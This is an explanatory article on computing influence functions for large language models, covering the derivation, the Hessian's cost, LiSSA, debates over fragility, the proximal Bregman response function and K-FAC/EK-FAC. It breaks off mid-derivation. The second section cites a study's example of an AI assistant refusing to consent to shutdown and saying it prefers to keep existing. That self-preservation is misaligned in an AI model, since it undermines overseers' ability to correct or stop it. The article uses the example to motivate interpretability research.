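# Influence functions for large language models with K-FAC and EK-FAC

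## What does an influence function calculate, and why was it out of reach for large models?

An influence function estimates how a trained model's behaviour would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to check whether single observations were swaying their results. For a large language model, it scores each training text by how far that text pushed the model towards a particular answer. The exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row for every parameter, and before 2023 nobody had got a usable approximation to work on a model with more than a few hundred million parameters. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which was developed to speed up training, and its refinement EK-FAC approximate this matrix in a form that is much easier to invert. Researchers from the University of Toronto and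 Anthropic then used EK-FAC to compute influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### The question, and the expensive way to answer it

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of error. The loss on a text is the sum, over its tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each one, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss and a confident wrong one adds a lot. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter. Training computes gradients on batches of text and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Developers first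 train the model on a very large general corpus (pretraing), then on a much smaller set of texts that shapes it into, for example, a helpful assistant (fine-tuning).

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and writes that it would prefer to go on existing and learning. This answer has several possible explanations. The model might be stitching together passages from its training data, or it might have absorbed something more general about how characters talk when they face their own end. Knowing which training texts contributed most to the answer would help to tell these explanations apart. Grosse, Bae and colleagues call the prompt and completion together a query. The candidate causes are training sequences, which are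 512-token stretches of the pretraining corpus.

The direct test of a training sequence's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the sequence, training again from scratch, and measuring how much the probability of the answer changes. This is infeasible for a large model because even one training run is expensive, and the test needs a new run for every sequence tested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about 500 million dollars on final training runs in 2024, and it reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year (Epoch AI, 2026). A corpus of one trillion tokens contains roughly two billion sequences of 512 tokens. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by training many models on random subsets of the data and recording which examples each model saw, but *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues,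 2021) notes that this can still take thousands of runs.

### Deriving the formula

Influence functions replace the second training run with calculus. Let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be the training examples, $\theta$ the vector of parameters and $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ the loss on example $z$. In the idealised account, training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\theta^\star=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta).$$

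Now give one example, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become a function of that weight:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal{J}(\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon=1/N$ is the same as adding another copy of the example to the data, and setting $\epsilon=-1/N$ is the same as deleting it. The influence function approximates the effect of these finite changes on the optimum by extrapolating linearly from the slope of $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ at $\epsilon=0$.

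To get the slope, start from the fact that every derivative vanishes at a minimum:

$$\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, guarantees under mild conditions that the solution of this equation moves smoothly as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

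$$\mathbf{H}\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-\mathbf{H}^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

Here $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope of the loss with respect to parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ changes. The whole matrix describes the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends in each direction.

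A shift in billions of parameters is not much use to a human reader, so the last step is to pick a measurable behaviour $f(\theta)$ and apply the chain rule:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

Grosse and colleagues take $f$ to be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Adding one copy of $z_m$ to the data then changes that log-probability by about $\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)/N$.

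The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training example's gradient gives the direction in which that example pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns this pull into a parameter change, which is large where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. The gradient of $f$ then converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. A parameter moves easily if moving it only slightly increases the loss on those points.

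The middle term, the inverse Hessian, is inconvenient, but leaving it out can make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang showed this on a small classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they took only the inner product of the two gradients, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. Including the inverse Hessian revealed that many of the 7s were harmful, because they look so unlike the test image that they make the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

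### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$, and is trained on the four pairs (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 5). The average loss is lowest at $\theta^\star=2$, and the Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 2.5. At $\theta=2$ the gradient of the loss on the pair (2, 5) is $(4-5)\times 2=-2$, so the pair's influence on $\theta$ is $2/2.5=0.8$. Deleting the pair corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/4$, so the formula predicts that $\theta$ will fall by 0.2, to 1.8. Refitting on the other three pairs gives 1.667. If the behaviour of interest, $f$, is the prediction at $x=3$, its gradient is 3, so the estimated fall in the prediction is 0.6, compared with a true fall of 1.0.

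That estimate is poor because one pair in four is a large share of the data. If we repeat the four pairs a hundred times, so that $N=400$, and delete one copy of (2, 5), the formula predicts that $\theta$ falls by 0.00200, and exact refitting gives 0.00201. A pretraining corpus has so many sequences that treating the removal of a whole example as an infinitesimal change in its weight should cause little error. The derivation also assumes that there is a unique optimum and that training reached it. This is a more serious problem, because large networks satisfy neither condition, and the estimates then need a different interpretation.

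### Adding, removing and the sign of the score

The sign of an influence score can differ between papers. Grosse and colleagues ask what would happen if a sequence were added, so a positive influence means the text makes the completion more likely. Other papers define influence by removal. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of the method on language-model pretraining, describes retraining "without a given training example", and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, compares the model with one fitted without a given sentence. Because the estimate is linear around $\epsilon=0$, adding and removing a sequence give values of equal size and opposite sign.

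The choice of $f$ can flip the sign again. Koh and Liang measure the effect of extra weight on the test *loss*, so a helpful example gets a negative score. Schioppa and colleagues subtract the loss with the example from the loss without it, so a helpful example gets a positive score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also puts a minus sign in front of the derivative, so a positive score means the model would lose confidence if the example were removed. These sign conventions don't affect which texts matter most to a query, only whether they appear at the top or the bottom of the list.

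### The size of the Hessian

A Hessian has one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has $(5.2\times10^{10})^2\approx 2.7\times10^{21}$ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill more than five billion one-terabyte disks. Inverting the matrix is even less feasible, since the standard method takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the parameter count, here about $1.4\times10^{32}$. A machine that performed $10^{18}$ operations a second would need over four million years to finish.

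The formula uses $\mathbf{H}^{-1}$ only in the product $\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{v}$ for a particular vector $\mathbf{v}$, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP). If $\mathbf{v}$ is the query's gradient, the researcher can compute one IHVP and take its inner product with each training sequence's gradient. Using the training gradients as $\mathbf{v}$ instead would require a separate IHVP for every sequence.

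LiSSA, for years the usual way to obtain that product, never writes the Hessian down. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, designed it as a training algorithm for convex problems, those whose loss surface is a single bowl, and Koh and Liang adapted it to influence functions. It rests on the fact that multiplying a vector by $\mathbf{H}$ is cheap even though storing $\mathbf{H}$ is impossible. The product $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{v}$ is just the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $\mathbf{v}$, and ordinary automatic differentiation delivers it for roughly the price of a gradient. LiSSA starts from $\mathbf{r}_0=\mathbf{v}$ and repeats

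$$\mathbf{r}_j=\mathbf{v}+(\mathbf{I}-\alpha\tilde{\mathbf{H}})\,\mathbf{r}_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{H}}$ is an estimate of the Hessian from a small random batch of training data and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that keeps the process from blowing up. After enough steps, $\alpha\mathbf{r}_j$ settles near $\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{v}$.

For a single parameter with curvature 0.5, $v=1$ and $\alpha=1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches the right answer, 2, halving the error at each step. If the curvature is 0.001 instead, the right answer is 1,000 and each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, so getting within one per cent takes about 4,600 steps. A network has both sharply curved and nearly flat directions, and the scaling factor has to be small enough for the sharpest, so the sequence converges very slowly in the flat ones.

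Step counts in practice are of that order. Koh and Liang used 5,000 steps, and averaged ten repeats, for a digit classifier with only 7,840 parameters (a single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images). A recent comparison on language models, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025), ran LiSSA for between 500 and 10,000 steps on batches of 32 examples. At 5,000 steps, one query takes at least as much computation as 160,000 single-example gradients. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps cannot run in parallel, and the whole calculation must be repeated for each new query. Schioppa and colleagues add that LiSSA needs careful tuning, and that its memory use can force it to estimate the Hessian from one example at a time, which reduces accuracy.

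### From robust statistics to 52 billion parameters

The name comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that a few unusual data points cannot badly distort. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what he called "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" to study how small disturbances in the data affect a result. The problems studied then were tiny by present standards; Koh and Liang cite a 1980 experiment with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

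Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning in 2017 and checked the predictions against actual retraining. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for their digit classifier. The correlation was still 0.86 for a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters whose training had not converged. They also used influence scores to trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing most of the young children from the data so that only four remained, three of whom had been readmitted. The model misjudged many children. Its coefficients didn't clearly show why, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when they computed influence scores for a misjudged child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as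 influential as the next patient.

Schioppa and colleagues, at Google, used a different shortcut to get from thousands of parameters to hundreds of millions. They kept only the few directions in which the loss curves most, which made the calculation three to four orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA. Their largest model was an image-recognition transformer (the type of network that also underlies today's language models) with 300 million parameters. According to Grosse and colleagues, this was the largest model to which anyone had applied influence functions before their own study. Going further mattered because, as Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains, most of the behaviour that interests safety researchers appears only in bigger models.

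The 2023 study went about 170 times further. Roger Grosse, a Toronto computer scientist who helped invent K-FAC in 2015, did the work as a visiting researcher at Anthropic with two of his students, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil. In a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) recounts that Nelson Elhage of Anthropic built the core infrastructure. According to his University of Toronto page, Grosse is now also on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he works on training data attribution, the general term for methods that trace a model's behaviour to the examples responsible.

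EK-FAC dealt with the IHVP, but the formula also needs the gradient of every candidate training sequence. Computing these gradients for an entire corpus costs about as much as pretraining the model, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars for models of the time. A naive search would repeat that expense for each new query.

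## What do the estimates mean for a network that never reached an optimum?

The influence formula assumes that there is a unique optimum and that training reached it, and large networks violate both assumptions. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, and the one it ends up with depends on its random starting values and the order of the data. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or to avoid learning the quirks of the training examples (overfitting).

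Both problems affect the inverse Hessian. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along one direction, and inverting the matrix means dividing by every eigenvalue. If a valley of settings is equally good, the loss is flat along the valley floor, so the eigenvalue there is zero and the matrix is singular (it has no inverse). If training stopped early, some eigenvalues may be negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the predicted change in that direction.

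### Tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much this matters in practice in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They trained networks of increasing size. For each network, they removed one training example at a time, continued training from the finished parameters, and compared the actual change in the loss on a test example with the predicted change. They measured agreement mainly by the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

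The smallest networks classified flowers in the Iris dataset, where computing the exact Hessian is feasible. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 when trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss, and the correlation varied greatly between images, from 0.92 down to 0.38 in a separate experiment with the smaller network. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both of the test images examined.

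Basu and colleagues doubted the ImageNet retraining results themselves. When they trained the model for two more passes through the full dataset, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million training images.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They also argued that rank correlation is a poor measure, because two of their networks scored about 0.85 but the predicted changes matched the true ones in only one. Finally, they criticized retraining from the finished parameters, which is meant to move the model slightly within the minimum it has already found. On MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the model had left that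 minimum.

They concluded that the existing tests give no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. That seems too generous, because agreement still fell sharply in their larger networks, and a flawed test doesn't show that the estimates are right either.

### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tried to find out where the disagreement comes from. The group was based mainly at the University of Toronto and included Roger Grosse. They set up a chain of problems that leads from leave-one-out retraining to the influence estimate and changes one thing at a time. Each change produces one gap or error:

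1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random values and continuing from the finished parameters. If there are many optima, the two can end in different places.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. This has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving away from their finished values.
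3. The non-convergence gap arises because a model that stopped early will keep improving if training continues, whether or not anyone removes an example.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing the true response to a change in weight with a straight line.
5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately, in this case with LiSSA.

For each network, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between the networks' outputs before and after each step. The table shows some of their results. The scale of the outputs differs between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

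| Network and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
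| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Logistic regression has a single optimum and training reached it, so the problem doesn't arise. For the neural networks, Bae and colleagues conclude that the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps dominate. This is broadly right, although the proximity gap is negligible in AlexNet. The transformer, the only language model in the set, has much larger linearisation and solver errors than the other networks, but they are still several times smaller than its three gaps.

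### The proximal Bregman response function

Unlike linearisation and solver error, which are calculation errors, the three gaps are differences in the problem being solved. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a problem that includes all three changes, and they call its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, $h_\theta(x_i)$ the network's outputs on input $x_i$, and $\ell(u,y_i)$ the loss when the outputs are $u$ and the correct answer is $y_i$. If example $z_m$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$, the PBRF is

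$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(h_\theta(x_i),h_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term penalises any change in the model's outputs on the training data. The middle term is the reweighted example's loss, with $\epsilon=-1/N$ for a deletion as before. The last term penalises changes in the parameters.

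$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at new outputs $u$ lies above the tangent drawn at the old outputs $u^s$:

$$D_i(u,u^s)=\ell(u,y_i)-\ell(u^s,y_i)-\nabla_u\ell(u^s,y_i)^\top(u-u^s).$$

If the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are, this divergence is never negative and equals zero at $u=u^s$. For the squared error $\tfrac12(u-y_i)^2$, it equals $\tfrac12(u-u^s)^2$, which does not depend on the correct answer $y_i$. For a language model, using the divergence amounts to replacing each actual next token in the training data with the probabilities the finished model assigns. The finished parameters are therefore optimal when $\epsilon=0$, no matter how early training stopped.

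In the 400-example version of the previous section's one-parameter model, the optimum is $\theta=2$. Suppose training stopped at 1.5. If we delete one copy of the pair (2, 5) and then train to convergence, $\theta$ rises to 1.998. Almost all of this rise is due to the extra training. With $\lambda=0$, the PBRF and the influence formula evaluated at 1.5 both give a fall of 0.0040. This is twice the fall at the true optimum, because the model fits the pair worse at 1.5, which doubles the gradient. So the estimate depends on where training stopped but leaves out the effect of training for longer.

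### The Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping

To get an influence formula from the PBRF, we differentiate its optimality condition with respect to $\epsilon$, as in the original derivation. This requires the second derivative of the first term at $\theta^s$. Let $\mathbf{J}_i$ be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $\mathbf{H}_i$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. By the chain rule, the second derivative has one part that contains $\mathbf{J}_i^\top\mathbf{H}_i\mathbf{J}_i$ and another that multiplies the slope of $D_i$ by the curvature of the network's outputs. The slope of $D_i$ is zero at the finished outputs, so only the part with $\mathbf{J}_i^\top\mathbf{H}_i\mathbf{J}_i$ survives:

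$$\frac{d\theta_{\text{PBRF}}}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s),\qquad \mathbf{G}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{J}_i^\top\mathbf{H}_i\mathbf{J}_i.$$

$\mathbf{G}$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. It is the Hessian we would get if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters, and it has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs. The influence of $z_m$ on a behaviour $f$ becomes

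$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ can still have eigenvalues of zero, so the formula needs damping. Adding $\lambda$ makes every eigenvalue positive and limits how far the parameters can move in nearly flat directions. With $\lambda=0.001$, the value used in most of these experiments, damping has almost no effect in a direction with curvature 1, but in a direction with curvature 0.000001 it reduces the factor that multiplies the gradient from a million to about a thousand. Bae and colleagues compare this to training for only a limited number of steps after the data changes. Stronger damping also reduces the solver and linearisation errors, but it widens the proximity gap.

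### Does this change the question to fit the answer?

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with actual changes in test loss for five networks trained on MNIST. The Spearman correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. They conclude that influence functions are "giving accurate answers to a different question" and are not necessarily fragile.

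The obvious objection is that the PBRF was chosen to suit the estimate. It already includes the warm start, the damping and the unfinished training, so none of these can cause a difference between the two. Good agreement therefore means that the linear approximation and the solver work well, not that retraining would give the same result. Whether a model would still object to being shut down if a certain text had never been in its corpus is a question about training from scratch, and these experiments found almost no correlation between the estimates and the results of training from scratch.

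Part of the defence is that ordinary retraining is a poor test for a model that stopped early, because it mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. To separate them, Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. On four datasets, the Pearson correlation (which compares the sizes of the changes as well as their order) between influence estimates and this difference was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single continued run. This is the best evidence for the estimates, because both runs use the real training loss without the penalties in the PBRF.

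They also argue that many uses of influence functions don't require the estimates to match the results of retraining. In one test they gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a subset of MNIST, then ranked all the images by how much removing each one would change the loss on that same image. The top 20 per cent of the PBRF's ranking contained over 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, and influence functions also helped to find them. But the test is fairly easy, because it only requires unusual examples to stand out.

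The defence is convincing if the aim is to find out which texts the finished model is sensitive to now. It is much weaker if the aim is to reconstruct how the model came to be as it is. A text that sent training towards one optimum rather than another could have had a large effect early on, and an estimate made around the finished model would miss it. (Some methods follow the whole training run instead, at a higher cost.)

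Later work has largely adopted the distinction. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls separating the target from the approximation a "major methodological lesson", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the PBRF its own subsection.

### Retraining is random

Even for someone who does care about retraining from scratch, a single retrained model is a noisy guide. The starting values and the order of the data are random, so two runs on identical data give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, so the effect of a training example is a change in that distribution.

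Removing one example from a large dataset shifts this distribution only slightly. Suppose the log-probability of an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a text lowers the average by 0.001. A researcher would have to train about 80,000 models with the text and 80,000 without it for that shift to be twice its standard error. Comparing one run of each would measure almost nothing but noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy", and in small experiments they found that common attribution methods approximate the distribution of retrained models well.

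This weakens the near-zero correlations as evidence against influence functions. Bae and colleagues retrained once per deleted example. They used the same starting values and, for most of the run, the same data order, but some noise may have remained. A method that predicted the average effect perfectly could still score badly on such a test.

Removing a training point can also change how much predictions vary from run to run while barely changing their average. In a toy regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one such point, whose removal made the predictions vary much more.

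They also derived influence functions without requiring a unique optimum, starting from unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step to find how the final parameters depend on an example's weight. They proved that if the run is long enough and its steps shrink at a suitable rate, this dependence approaches the influence formula at whichever local minimum the run reaches, apart from a component along flat directions. On a small concrete-strength dataset, the correlation between the unrolled and influence-function results rose to about 0.9 late in training. This restores some of the link with retraining that the PBRF lacks. However, the proof assumes that training converges to a local minimum, so it doesn't cover a model whose training stopped early.

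### The effects of groups do not simply add up

Removing many examples at once can give a clearer signal from retraining, as Basu and colleagues suggested for ImageNet. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' influences, but this can be far off. In the one-parameter model trained to its optimum, deleting one of the hundred copies of (2, 5) lowers $\theta$ by 0.002, so the sum for all hundred is 0.2. Refitting without any of them lowers $\theta$ by 0.333. The sum is too small because deleting a copy changes $\theta$ less while the other copies remain.

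Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested the sum on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model and retraining from scratch. Its rank correlation with the true effects was strong on MNIST but close to zero in the harder cases. The parameters' response to reweighting is one source of error, as in the example above. Another is the curvature of the behaviour $f$, which they take to be a loss. Writing $\mathbf{u}_i=\mathbf{H}^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta^\star)$ for the parameter shift due to example $i$, they correct for this curvature by adding a term for every pair in the group $S$:

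$$\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}\mathbf{u}_i^\top\,\nabla^2 f\,\mathbf{u}_j.$$

A pair's contribution is large and positive when both examples change the behaviour in similar ways. Adding this term raised the rank correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67.

The problem also affects people who use influence scores to choose training data. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 with the correction. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so each new one adds little.

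The sum ranked groups more accurately in *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026). But the groups were random, so they should contain less overlap than groups chosen for their similarity, and the paper compared the sum with the PBRF rather than with retraining. Choi and colleagues also split a random tenth of the MNIST training images into two clusters and found that the clusters had opposite effects on several digit classes. A group total near zero can therefore mean either that none of the members mattered much or that they had large effects that cancelled out.

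## How do K-FAC and EK-FAC make the curvature cheap to invert?

An influence estimate requires multiplying the query's gradient by $(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}$, and LiSSA has to compute this product from scratch for every query. K-FAC replaces $\mathbf{G}$ with a simpler matrix that can be inverted exactly with little compute. It needs only two small matrices per layer, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues, which can be badly wrong.

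### From faster training to influence functions

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC as a way to train networks faster. Ordinary gradient descent, like LiSSA, moves slowly along flat directions because the sharpest directions limit its step size. Multiplying the gradient by an inverse curvature matrix corrects this. Earlier methods computed this product iteratively, sometimes using hundreds of matrix-vector products per update. A K-FAC update takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient descent update. On three standard test problems, in which networks learned to compress and reconstruct images, K-FAC with momentum made far more progress per update than well-tuned gradient descent and was much faster overall.

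Martens and Grosse credit Tom Heskes with proposing an approximation similar to K-FAC's central idea in 2000, but they found that his simpler form of damping could not produce good updates on its own.

The original K-FAC handles only networks in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next. Grosse and Martens (2016) extended it to the convolutional networks used for images in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, and Martens and other colleagues extended it to recurrent networks in 2018. A different group, George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), proposed EK-FAC as a better optimiser in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*.

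During training, every update changes the parameters, so any curvature estimate soon goes out of date. Martens and Grosse found that inverting their matrices could take up most of the computation in an update, and they did it only once every 20 updates. George and colleagues repeated the equivalent step every 50 to 500 updates. Even so, few developers use such methods. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, explain that an optimiser can usually make better use of the extra computation by taking more steps, since each step relies on a noisy gradient anyway. Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, ignores interactions between parameters and keeps one scaling factor for each.

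Influence functions are computed for a single finished model. Its parameters no longer change, so a researcher can compute and invert the matrices once, then use the result for every query. Precision also matters more than in optimisation, because later steps can correct a slightly wrong optimiser step, whereas an error in the inverse curvature directly affects the influence scores.

### The Fisher matrix and its sampled labels

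Martens and Grosse designed K-FAC to approximate the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the model's predictions. Let $p(\hat y\mid x,\theta)$ be the probability that the model gives to output $\hat y$ for input $x$. The Fisher matrix is

$$\mathbf{F}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\hat y}\big[\mathcal{D}\theta\,\mathcal{D}\theta^\top\big],\qquad \mathcal{D}\theta=\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat y\mid x,\theta).$$

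The inputs $x$ come from the training data, but the labels $\hat y$ are sampled from the model's own predictions. Grosse and colleagues call the resulting gradients pseudo-gradients because they differ from the ones used in training.

For a language model, $\mathbf{F}$ is exactly equal to $\mathbf{G}$. To see why, consider a single token. The network's last layer produces a raw score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns these scores into a vector of probabilities $\mathbf{p}$. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is

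$$\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf{p})-\mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top,$$

which does not depend on the token that actually came next. This is the matrix in the middle of the Gauss-Newton formula. The gradient of $\log p(\hat y)$ with respect to the scores is $\mathbf{e}_{\hat y}-\mathbf{p}$, where $\mathbf{e}_{\hat y}$ has a 1 in the position of token $\hat y$ and zeros elsewhere. If we draw $\hat y$ from $\mathbf{p}$ and average the outer product of this gradient with itself, we also get $\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf{p})-\mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top$. The rest of the network enters both formulas in the same way, so the two matrices are equal.

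The labels must be sampled from the model for this to work. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The curvature with respect to the first token's score is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. If we sample the label, the gradient is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1, so its average square is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$, which equals the curvature. If we use the real next token instead, and it is the first one every time, the average square is 0.01. We would then underestimate the curvature by a factor of nine because the model predicts this text well.

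The matrix built from real labels is called the empirical Fisher. George and colleagues used it, although their method works with either real or sampled labels. Martens and Grosse report that, in their experience, the empirical Fisher performed worse than the true Fisher. Grosse and colleagues used sampled labels for their language models.

The researcher runs the model on a real training sequence, samples a token from the model's prediction at each position, and backpropagates as if the sampled tokens were the correct answers. The inputs remain the real text because $\mathbf{G}$ describes the model's predictions on real text, so the token sampled at one position usually differs from the token the model reads at the next. The loss must be the sum over tokens, not the mean. Taking the mean over 512 tokens would divide the curvature by 512 but the outer product of the gradients by $512^2$,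 so the two matrices would no longer match.

### From one large matrix to two small ones

Suppose a layer has $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. It multiplies its input vector $\mathbf{a}$ by a $P\times M$ weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ to get $\mathbf{s}=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{a}$. (If the layer also adds a constant to each output, we can include the constants in $\mathbf{W}$ by giving $\mathbf{a}$ an extra entry that always equals 1.) The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ affects only output $i$, and it does so in proportion to input $j$. The gradient for that weight is therefore the gradient at output $i$ times input $j$, and the gradient for the whole matrix is an outer product:

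$$\mathcal{D}\mathbf{W}=\mathcal{D}\mathbf{s}\,\mathbf{a}^\top.$$

If we stack the columns of this matrix into one long vector, we can write it as

$$\mathcal{D}\theta_\ell=\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathcal{D}\mathbf{s}.$$

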